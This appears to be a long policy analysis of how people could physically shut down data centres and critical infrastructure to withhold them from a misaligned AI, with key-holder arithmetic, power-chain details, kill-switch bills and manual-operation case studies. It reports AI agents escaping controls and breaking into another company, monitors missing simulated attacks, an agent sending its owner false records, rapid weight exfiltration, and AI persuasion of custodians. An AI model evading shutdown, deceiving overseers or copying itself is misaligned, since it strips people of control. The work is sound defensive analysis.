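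US rules on autonomous weapons come mainly from Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that people also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

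The Senate committee's draft would make the requirement more specific. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. The system would need "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" and would have to record how it selected targets. These requirements are useful, but an on-screen menu could satisfy the one for manual control. If Congress wants to keep a weapon out of software's reach, it should specify in the law where the control must be, for example in the firing circuit at the launcher, with a contact that only a person standing there can close.

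The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, while the administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them. In June, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By September, critics at a Washington hearing were warning that AI could pick targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

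The Senate's rules were not yet law in the autumn. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with the Senate committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong limits on military AI in the final bill.

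### How many people should hold keys

Suppose three people each hold a key, and equipment starts only if all three turn them. An adversary tries to win over each of them separately. If each yields with probability 0.1, and their choices are independent, the chance that all three yield is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose the adversary also sends a forged order, which would convince all three at once with probability 0.05. The total becomes

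0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The forged order accounts for nearly all of the risk. Adding a fourth key holder would only reduce the risk to about 0.0501, but checking orders better, so that the 0.05 fell to 0.005, would reduce it to about 0.006. The same was true of the identical trip channels earlier, where making the channels less alike helped more than adding another.

Even 0.001 isn't small for an adversary who can try often. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is

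1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each attempt has a 0.051 probability of success, the adversary has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. An AI system could contact the staff of a thousand sites with little effort. This ability matters most if any site will do. An adversary that needs one particular power station can't keep trying, because the staff there will become suspicious after the first failure.

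Requiring several people to stop a machine makes stopping it less reliable. If three people must all act, and each has a 10% chance of being unavailable or talked out of it, the stop works with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If any one of them can stop the machine, the stop fails only when all three are unavailable or talked out of it, so it works 99.9% of the time.

The table uses the same assumed figures for three key holders.

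| People who must act | Adversary gets the equipment started | A needed stop works |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

No single row is best for both stopping and restarting, so one person should be able to stop the equipment, but several should have to agree before anyone can restart or release it. This means wiring the stop switches in series in a circuit that must stay closed for the machine to run, so that opening any one of them stops it. A separate restart circuit should need every key.

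If a legitimate restart needs three people who are each absent one day in ten, it will fail 27% of the time. An owner could train five people and require any three of them, which would make a restart possible 99.1% of the time. But the adversary's chance would rise from 0.1% to about 0.9%, because it would have more people to choose from.

The other drawback is false stops. If each of three people has a 1% chance per year of wrongly stopping the equipment, the chance of a false stop is about 3% a year. That is acceptable for a data centre with a backup elsewhere, but it may not be for a hospital's power supply or a reactor's cooling pumps, where stopping is dangerous. For those it would be better to require two people to stop the equipment, or to let one person switch it to a safe operating mode instead of turning it off.

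The Minuteman system deliberately departs from the rule. Wiese reports that several launch centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The Air Force doesn't want one captured or mutinous crew to be able to disarm the force. People who want to withhold infrastructure from a misaligned AI would usually want a single objector to be able to block a release, because a wrongful release would be worse for them than a wrongful stop.

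### Persuasion and impersonation

The 0.1 and 0.05 above are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often an AI can talk a trained custodian into turning a key. RAND, a research institute, considers persuasion an uncertain route for an AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments on ordinary people.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated online against either another person or the AI model GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

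Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to deceiving a custodian in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. In their experiment with 1,242 participants, quiz takers could earn money for correct answers while a persuader, either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them. When arguing for wrong answers, the model succeeded about 46% of the time and the humans about 35%.

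If three custodians were as easy to mislead as those quiz takers, and the model misled each one independently, it would mislead all three about 10% of the time. That is a hundred times the 0.001 in the example, but real custodians should be much harder to mislead. They may go to prison for turning a key without authority, whereas the quiz takers only lost a small bonus for a wrong answer. Custodians also have training, a colleague beside them, and usually no reason to discuss the matter with a stranger.

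Other differences favour the AI. The experiments used brief conversations, and a real adversary could spend months getting to know someone. The models they used are also old now. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The more persuasive models also made more false statements, which wouldn't deter an adversary.

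Impersonation worries careful security staff more, because it can deceive every key holder at once. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played volunteers recordings of real and cloned voices. The volunteers judged a clone and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time. A supervisor's voice on the telephone is therefore poor evidence that the supervisor is speaking.

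Trained staff have fallen for such fakes. In early 2024 a finance employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. He then checked the order through a second channel, a video call with what looked like his colleagues, but the criminals had set up the call and faked everyone else on it. He sent them about $25 million.

A custodian should choose the second channel, for example by calling back on a number from a paper list, preferably over a different network. For the most serious actions, a sealed code or a visit in person is better still. The great strength of the missile crews' procedure is that an order without the right code is invalid, however convincing the caller. A power station could adopt the same rule for restarting equipment at little cost. It shouldn't require a code for stopping equipment, because a worker who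 sees smoke must be able to act immediately.

### Bribery, coercion and insiders

An adversary that can't fool custodians might bribe or threaten them. The US military tries to screen out people who are vulnerable to this. According to the Department of Defense, anyone with unescorted access to nuclear weapons must first pass a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a records check and an interview, and then undergo periodic reviews. The two-person rule also requires each person to understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who can't read the commands an engineer is typing doesn't qualify as the second person.

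The department also separates knowledge of how someone might defeat a weapon's controls from access to the weapon. A Department of Defense directive bars people with "Sigma 14" clearance, which covers that knowledge, from two-person teams that can reach a weapon. A power company could likewise keep the engineers who design its interlocks off the list of key holders.

Trying to bribe several custodians is risky. Suppose that each one accepts with probability 0.1, reports the approach with probability 0.6 and otherwise keeps quiet. An adversary who approaches all three has a 0.1% chance of winning over all of them and a 94% chance of being reported by at least one. This works only if custodians can report an approach without getting into trouble, and if the report reaches a person. An email to the security office is not enough if the adversary controls the mail server.

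The calculation also assumes that colleagues decide independently, which they often don't. In August 2007 Air Force crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours, because several teams in turn had skipped the required checks. In 2014 the Air Force implicated about 90 Minuteman officers at one base, all of whom had passed the screening, in cheating on proficiency tests.

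Owners can make key holders more independent by choosing them from different departments, or even different employers, and by changing the pairs often. Threats to a key holder's family are harder to deal with. It helps if no key holder knows in advance who will hold the other key that day, and if they have an agreed code word that means "I am being forced".

Screening can also select for the wrong quality. Wiese writes that the reliability programme removes both people who might launch without an order and people who are less likely to turn their keys when ordered. This makes sense for a deterrent. But readiness to refuse matters more than readiness to obey when someone's job is to withhold power from a machine that may be giving orders in a manager's name. The owner would have to promise in writing not to punish a refusal made in good faith.

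## Shutting down a data centre by hand

Cutting power to the computers that run AI is harder than it sounds, because engineers design data centres to keep running when the power fails.

### From the grid to the chips

Designs vary, but electricity usually reaches the computers in a large data centre like this:

1. A high-voltage line from the grid feeds the site's substation, where transformers lower the voltage.
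2. Switchgear, a row of cabinets holding large breakers, divides the power among separate blocks of the site.
3. In each block, a transfer switch connects either the grid feed or a backup generator, which usually burns diesel.
4. The power passes through a battery system called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A common type turns all the incoming alternating current into direct current, keeps its batteries charged, and makes fresh alternating current for the servers.
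5. Smaller breakers and cables carry the power to racks of servers, where power supplies convert it to the low voltage that chips need.

If someone opens the utility breaker, which connects the site to the grid, the servers keep running because the batteries take over at once. A controller in each block waits a few seconds in case the grid comes back, then starts the generator. Once the generator is up to speed, often within about ten seconds, the transfer switch connects it and the batteries start to recharge. The batteries only have to last a few minutes, but the generators can run until they run out of fuel, often a day or more without a delivery.

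*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, and calls cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". Opening the utility breaker may do even less at sites that generate their own electricity from gas.

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and pumps, chillers and fans release it outdoors. If the chillers stop while the servers and pumps keep going, the cooling water warms at a rate of

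P/(mc)

where P is the heat the servers produce, m the mass of the water and c its specific heat, about 4,190 joules per kilogram per degree. For example, if servers put 2.5 megawatts into a loop holding 10 tonnes of water, the water warms by about 3.6°C a minute and is 20°C hotter in under six minutes. Servers that get too hot slow down and then switch themselves off.

It is better to cut power to the servers and leave the cooling on. Stopping the cooling would also stop the servers, but the heat may damage equipment, and software inside each server often controls when it switches off.

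### Emergency power-off buttons

Some computer rooms have a red emergency power-off (EPO) button that cuts the power to everything in them. Its main purpose is to protect firefighters from electric shock. The server room described in UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* has one at each exit door, under a cover.

The US National Electrical Code requires an emergency power off (EPO) system only in some rooms. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, a guide in an electricians' trade magazine, says owners may use more flexible wiring, which adds some fire risk, if they install a system that disconnects both the computers and the room's dedicated cooling equipment. TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button* says people often misread the rule. In most places, owners who don't use the more flexible wiring don't need the button.

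An EPO circuit typically sends current to a shunt coil in each breaker that feeds the room, like the coils that opened Salem's breakers in 1983. It also has to switch off the battery system, or the batteries will take over as they do in a power cut. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* warns that a computer with a built-in battery also keeps running after someone uses the room's EPO, unless a cable connects the room's circuit to the computer's own.

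To turn off a whole block and keep it off, staff have to deal with the grid, the batteries and the generator:

- The utility feed has a breaker that staff can open and, on many models, padlock.
- The generator needs a lockout, which stops it from starting or from supplying power. Its control panel usually has an "off" setting, but on many machines this is only an input to a digital controller. A padlock on the generator's open output breaker is more reliable.
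- The battery system has an output breaker between it and the servers. Opening this breaker stops the servers whatever the grid and generator are doing, provided that nobody has closed the bypass that lets staff service the batteries.

An EPO button may fail the three tests for a human-only control point. EPI-AP explains in its advice on data-centre certification that a fire alarm panel or a building management system can also trigger the EPO function. A building management system is software that typically runs the cooling and alarms. If it's connected to the EPO circuit, an intruder could use it to cut power to the room. A person could still press the button, but some buttons only send a signal to a processor in the battery system, and an intruder who reprogrammed the processor might be able to make it ignore the signal.

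Many operators would rather not have the button. According to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*, accidental presses used to be a major cause of data-centre outages, usually because someone mistook the button for a door release. Some people also pressed it as sabotage. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* says the industry spent years persuading the code's publisher to drop the rule that put a button at every exit. Since 2011, owners have been able to use a single switch in a nearby room if the inspector approves, and the code includes an exception for "critical operations data systems".

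Some owners of older sites then had to decide whether to remove buttons they no longer needed. In *EPOs good or evil*, a post on an electricians' forum, Wingrider described having to make this decision as the official responsible for a data centre during an upgrade. Wingrider asked whether the code, which is meant to protect life and property, should protect those of the people in the building or those of the people who depend on the computers. In *Emergency Power Off for IT rooms when required*, on the same forum, jlg16, an electrical engineer planning a small computer room, preferred not to install a button unless the code explicitly required one.

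These are reasonable decisions about fire and outages, made by people who weren't thinking about misaligned AI. But an owner can probably build a very large AI data centre in most of the US without any button that turns off the computers. Where buttons exist, each usually covers only one room.

### An illustration: 120 devices

Suppose a 100-megawatt site has 40 blocks of 2.5 megawatts, each with a utility feed, a battery system and a generator. To shut the site down completely, staff have to operate 3 × 40 = 120 devices. If each device takes three minutes, including walking to it and padlocking it, the job takes 360 minutes of work, or about an hour for six teams. All these figures are assumptions, and a night shift may not have six teams. Some data centres have no staff on site.

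The order matters because if the teams open the 40 utility breakers first, the generators start and keep the computers running. If they open the battery output breakers first, all the computers are off after about 20 minutes, and the teams can then lock out the generators and utility feeds.

Even 20 minutes may be too long. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fill one terabyte. Over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second, the model could copy them to another site in

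8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. So the first team should unplug the site's outside network cables. There are far fewer of these than breakers, and unplugging them leaves the servers on for investigators to examine. The model could still use whatever is connected to it inside the fence, including the building management system, so the other teams shouldn't wait.

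A hardwired trip circuit would be much faster, since one button could open all 40 battery output breakers and block the generators within seconds. But an accidental press or a saboteur could do the same. The owner can reduce the damage by dividing the site among several buttons.

| Arrangement | Controls to operate | Time for six teams | Most that one wrong action can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every device by hand | 120 | About 60 minutes | 2.5 megawatts |
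| One button per block | 40 | About 20 minutes | 2.5 megawatts |
| One button per eight blocks | 5 | About 3 minutes | 20 megawatts |
| One button for the site | 1 | 3 minutes or less | 100 megawatts |

Suppose each button has a 1% chance per year of a wrong press, and stopping the whole site costs $10 million. With one button, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. With five buttons, wrong presses are five times as likely, but each costs $2 million, so the expected loss is again $100,000. The same is true for 40 buttons. But with more buttons, the worst single mistake stops less of the site. An outage of the whole site probably costs more than five times as much as an outage of a fifth of it, because customers have no running blocks to move their work to.

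Five buttons look like the best compromise for this site. With several teams, pressing five takes hardly any longer than pressing one, and a lone saboteur would have to visit five places. The owner could leave out any block that runs a hospital's records or an emergency call centre, and require two people to turn it off. The trip circuit's wiring should not connect to the building management system.

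A dead control battery could make the button useless, so staff should test the circuit one block at a time and remain able to open all 120 devices by hand.

### Who may restart it

Restarting the site should require several key holders, as with other equipment. The owner could fit the trip circuit with a relay that stays tripped until someone resets it with a key, and padlock the battery output breakers so that software can't close them again. The keys could belong to the site manager, someone from the AI developer and someone from outside both companies.

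Turning off the power leaves a model's weights on the storage drives, so if staff simply restore the power, the same software may start again with the same access. They should restart the cooling first, then the blocks a few at a time, and keep the network unplugged until investigators have examined the drives.

A sudden power cut also destroys whatever the servers held only in working memory, which may include evidence of what the model was doing. If the model isn't causing immediate harm, it may be worth unplugging the network and recording that memory before cutting the power.

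### What AI companies have

AI companies' shutdown plans work almost entirely through software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reports that there is "no single plug to pull" because powerful models run across many computers.

OpenAI recently changed its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But 30 minutes could be too long in an attack as fast as the one in Booz Allen's lab test. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases, which would be quicker but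 would remove people from the decision.

Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, and has focused on testing whether the monitors work. It ran 40 simulated attacks through ten monitoring trials. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The results are from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the monitors may have improved since.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an AI agent needs. This can stop an ordinary agent quickly, but it is less useful against one that has obtained other credentials, which Colgan and colleagues say agents have already done.

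These remote digital controls are all quicker and more precise than a breaker, and a company should try them first. But an AI system with enough access could disable them or feed them false information, so they can't replace a physical control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile system would try to make several safeguards fail at once, so such a failure may not be a coincidence.

### Laws on shutting down AI

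In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face incident, members of Congress from both parties introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down.

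The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as one in which a model kills ten people, causes $100 million of damage or interferes with a shutdown instruction. A company could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The department would have to verify compliance and could inspect the site to do so.

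The bill does not require a breaker, a button or any other physical means of cutting power, so a company could comply with software alone. It also has no procedure for restarting a model. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the bill was still in committee in mid-September.

California is working on similar powers. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been part of a bill he vetoed in 2024. Under recommendations an expert panel published in November, the state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down (*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). The demonstration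 is the most useful part, especially if inspectors ask staff to shut the system down without using the company's network. The recommendations aren't law yet. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September.

Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to a rogue AI today. If the companies involved wouldn't act, the realistic route would be through the courts. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The House bill, for example, has detailed deadlines for appeals but doesn't mention batteries or generators.

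The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes a mandatory switch in principle, arguing that it would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. The argument has some force against a single remote switch for every copy of a widely used model, because an attacker who took control of the switch could stop every service that depends on the model. It is much weaker against a locked button in one building.

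### Texas Senate Bill 6

Grid operators have a different reason to disconnect data centres. When electricity runs short, they have to cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 partly because its grid operator, ERCOT, couldn't make large customers cut their use in an emergency, according to McGuireWoods' *Texas Senate Bill 6 Significantly Expands Regulatory Oversight Over Large Loads*.

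Utility Dive reports that data centres and other large, non-critical customers on the transmission grid must now accept power cuts when ERCOT is disconnecting customers. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* adds that, with some exceptions, utilities must have the procedures and equipment to cut a new large customer's load before connecting that customer. Customers using at least 75 megawatts can also join a voluntary programme, in which they get at least 24 hours' notice and can reduce their use or switch to backup generators.

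The law would be a poor way to stop an AI system. Its purpose is to relieve the grid, and a data centre can do that by switching to its own generators while its computers keep running. The disconnection is usually controlled digitally too, because utilities normally open such breakers by remote command from a control room. An attacker who took over the control room could disconnect several large sites at once, and the sudden drop in demand could disturb the whole grid.

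The new equipment could still be used in a physical shutdown if each large customer's connection has a disconnect that a utility worker can open and padlock at the substation. The worker could then keep grid power off from outside the data centre, but people inside would still have to shut off the batteries and generators.

### Proposals for halting AI computing

Several proposals would put the control inside the chips. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a research institute, proposed chips that run only with a valid digital licence. According to Hall, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a signal that must reach each data-centre chip every minute, or the chip stops. This design is fail-safe in the same way as a reactor's trip relays, and it would work even at a site with no human-only control point. But software still sends and checks the signal. An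 attacker could keep the chips running by stealing the means of producing valid signals, or stop every chip that relied on the signals by blocking them.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives chip-level restrictions its lowest readiness rating, meaning that working prototypes are missing or important details are undefined. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against attempts to get around them. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing controls on a whole data centre. It makes sense to start with these measures, since they are ready now and authorities have to know where the chips are before anyone can turn them off.

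Rosenfeld's *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (2026) calls for mechanical breakers with no internet connection that would cut the power automatically in an emergency. The breakers would be easy to make, but it is unclear what would trip them. The bolt in a turbine responds to speed, whereas a model attacking a power grid may draw the same current as one translating a novel, so telling them apart takes software or a person.

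### When the model is somewhere else

Everything so far assumes that the dangerous model is at one known site. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that doing it globally would be almost impossible.

Companies commonly run the same model at many sites, and shutting down one of them may only move the work to the others. Suppose a model runs at 20 sites, and each local shutdown works 95% of the time. If the shutdowns succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 work is

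0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so at least one copy will probably survive. People can try again at the sites where the shutdown failed, but by then the model may have copied itself further.

The number of places to search is also growing. *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025) reports that in October 2025 large customers were asking to connect 205 gigawatts to the Texas grid, up from 56 gigawatts a year earlier, and that data centres made up 70% of the total. The data centres' share would equal more than 1,400 sites of the size in the illustration, though many of them will never be built. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so a copy may be at a much smaller site that nobody is watching.

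Colgan and colleagues give the example of an AI agent running in a data centre where many companies rent space. A medium-sized firm has adapted a licensed model, and the original developer has no control over the result. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while sending its owner false records, so the owner sees nothing wrong. Once investigators know which building the agent is in, they still have to find out which racks it uses. If they can't, they have to turn off the other tenants' machines too. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) argues more generally that broader shutdowns cause more disruption, so officials need to know in advance who controls each switch and how to reach them.

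If copies of an AI have spread to personal computers, shutting down data centres by hand won't stop it. Barnett and colleagues aren't sure that stopping such a system is technically feasible. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme measures such as shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and using specialised AI to fight the rogue one. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they are meant to protect.

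A manual shutdown is therefore most useful early, while a model is still on hardware that people can find. It is also useful for stopping the training of a new model, which needs much more computing in fewer places. In both cases the people on site have to act before they are certain, and Vermeer thinks companies have little incentive to do that. A shutdown immediately loses them money and customers, even if it later proves unnecessary.

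## Keeping staff able to run equipment by hand

One person can press a shutdown button, but running a waterworks or a power network by hand takes many people for as long as nobody can trust the computers, which may be months.

### What manual operation needs besides a switch

Suppose the crew of a small waterworks stop trusting their screens. They now have to start and stop pumps by hand to keep the water tower from emptying or overflowing, and set the chlorine dose themselves. The pumps have hardwired selectors and push-buttons, but the crew need much more than these controls.

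| Need | Use at the waterworks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| People | Covering the pump house and the tower on every shift | There are enough for one shift but not for the next |
| Local instruments | Reading the tower's level and the pipes' pressure | The "local" gauge is a display that a PLC drives |
| Paper procedures | Finding normal settings and the order of steps | They describe the pumps before the last upgrade |
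| Radios | Telling the pump house that the tower is full | The signal passes through the company's network |
| Spare parts | Replacing whatever the attack ruined | The only supplier is months behind |
| Fuel | Running generators and vehicles | The local filling station has no power for its pumps |
| Practice | Doing all this quickly and safely | Nobody on shift has ever done it |

If each of the seven is in order 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are in order at once only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The 90% and the independence are assumptions, but an owner who pays for everything except the radios may still be unable to run the plant.

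### The 2015 blackout in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distribution company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves. According to the timeline in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017), the attackers started opening breakers at 3.30 p.m. and were doing so at three companies within about half an hour. At 4.10, staff at one company disabled the administrator account the attackers were using, but they carried on with another account. One company cut off remote access in time to save a single substation.

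About 225,000 customers lost power. Whitehead and colleagues put the loss at more than 130 megawatts and more than 50 substations. Assante and Lee, with Tim Conway, also studied the attack for the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. Their report, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), counts at least 27 substations but describes that figure as probably too low.

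The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and corrupted the software in the converters that carried commands to substation equipment. The manufacturer couldn't repair the converters, so the companies couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even with new computers in the control room.

Thousands of automated calls also jammed the telephone lines. E-ISAC and SANS thought the calls were mainly meant to frustrate customers, but Whitehead and colleagues report that Kyivoblenergo, which serves the area around Kyiv, later said the calls had slowed its response. Its screens were down, and customers couldn't get through to report outages.

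The companies shut down their control systems and sent crews to the substations. According to SANS, the crews switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo restored power to all its customers by 6.56 p.m., and all three companies finished within three to six hours of losing power. The crews could do this because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, according to an EnergyWire report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

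Returning to normal operations took far longer. In late February 2016, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* described all three companies as still running "under constrained operations". Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that more than two months after the attack, the companies were still working the substations by hand because they couldn't operate the breakers remotely. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they didn't trust their networks.

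The case is good evidence that manual controls can defeat an attack on the computers, but the crews also had several advantages. The attackers had opened breakers without seriously damaging the grid. Power stations and the national transmission network kept working, so electricity was available once crews closed the breakers. The day was unusually mild for December, and hospitals in the region had backup generators.

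The task was also fairly simple. SANS points out that a distribution network keeps supplying power without its control computers unless something changes its state. After closing a breaker, a crew could mostly leave it alone. A gas turbine needs constant adjustment, so the plant crew in the earlier illustration would have had a much harder job. SANS warns that even distribution companies may not be able to restore large areas by hand if they rely more on automation.

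### Norsk Hydro in 2019

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept most of its production going by hand after a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Hydro reports in its summary that four of its five business areas produced close to normal levels, using "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The exception was Extruded Solutions, which pushes aluminium through shaped openings to make parts such as window frames.

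Hydro (2019) reported that Extruded Solutions was running at about half its normal capacity on 21 March, with some plants relying on stock to keep delivering. By 26 March, Hydro reported 70–80%. Its preliminary estimate of the cost of the first full week was 300–350 million kroner, mostly from lost margins and sales in Extruded Solutions. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) estimated the cost for the quarter at 400–450 million kroner, or about $50 million.

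The difference between the business areas probably has a lot to do with how much information each one needs. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, whereas an extrusion plant needs to know which customer ordered which shape. Workers can run a press by hand and still not know what to make. An owner planning for manual operation should therefore print the current orders as well as the operating instructions. For a power company, the equivalent of the orders is the list of critical customers.

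### The SANS survey of 2026

SANS asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports the answers from the survey, which SANS published in November:

- 15% said they were fully capable.
- 34% said they were partially capable.
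- 40% didn't know.

Security chiefs were much more confident in a separate SANS survey, which asked what would happen if an attacker completely compromised their company's office computers. All respondents expected production to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time on manual controls.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions. A plant whose OT still works after losing the office network may not need manual operation, and "for a time" could mean less than 48 hours. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) also notes that SANS called the leadership sample smaller but didn't give its size. Still, the 62% are counting on manual controls, and the people who know the plants best often can't say whether those controls would last 48 hours.

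Only 29% of the companies test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. The leaders said that 83% of incident rehearsal programmes require IT security staff to attend, but only 58% require plant managers and the frontline operators who would have to turn the valves.

Many companies also depend on a few veteran employees. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two of them would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Only 5% reported no such reliance. A third are using AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. The most common investment is in detecting threats, which is useful but doesn't provide staff who can run equipment by hand.

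Among companies that test every year and include OT in their recovery plans, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Testing may well help, but these are the companies' own forecasts, and well-run companies are more likely to test. Hinton cites a finding by Cohesity, which sells data-recovery products, that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Seven vendors sponsored the SANS survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. They have more to gain from the rise in reported attacks than from the answers about manual operation.

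### How people lose the skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a company might have so few people who can take over. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. Because the automation usually works, the operator gets little practice. When it fails, something is already wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

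Bainbridge also saw that the problem wouldn't show at first, because the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running the old plant by hand. Their successors wouldn't have that experience. The one or two veterans in the SANS survey may be the last people at some sites with it. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or use a simulator if that was too dangerous. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would hardly ever have to step in.

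Later evidence suggests that some skills fade much faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

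In one field study, doctors did worse at examinations without AI after they had begun using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall.

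The pilots' results are probably a fair guide to what plant operators would forget, though neither study involved a power station. Most people who have closed a breaker by hand could do it again years later, but it is harder to retain the ability to judge which breaker to close first or notice that a gauge has stuck.

### An illustration: 300 substations

Suppose a power company has 300 substations where nobody normally works. Keeping one person at each around the clock would take 1,500 employees, using the earlier assumption of five per post. At $120,000 each, they would cost $180 million a year, and most would have almost nothing to do.

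In an emergency, the company could cover the same posts with 600 people working 12-hour shifts without days off. That might work for a few days, but not for the "weeks to months" in CISA's isolation target. E-ISAC and SANS suggest arranging help from other companies, which is sensible if the attack is local, but in a national attack those companies will need their own staff.

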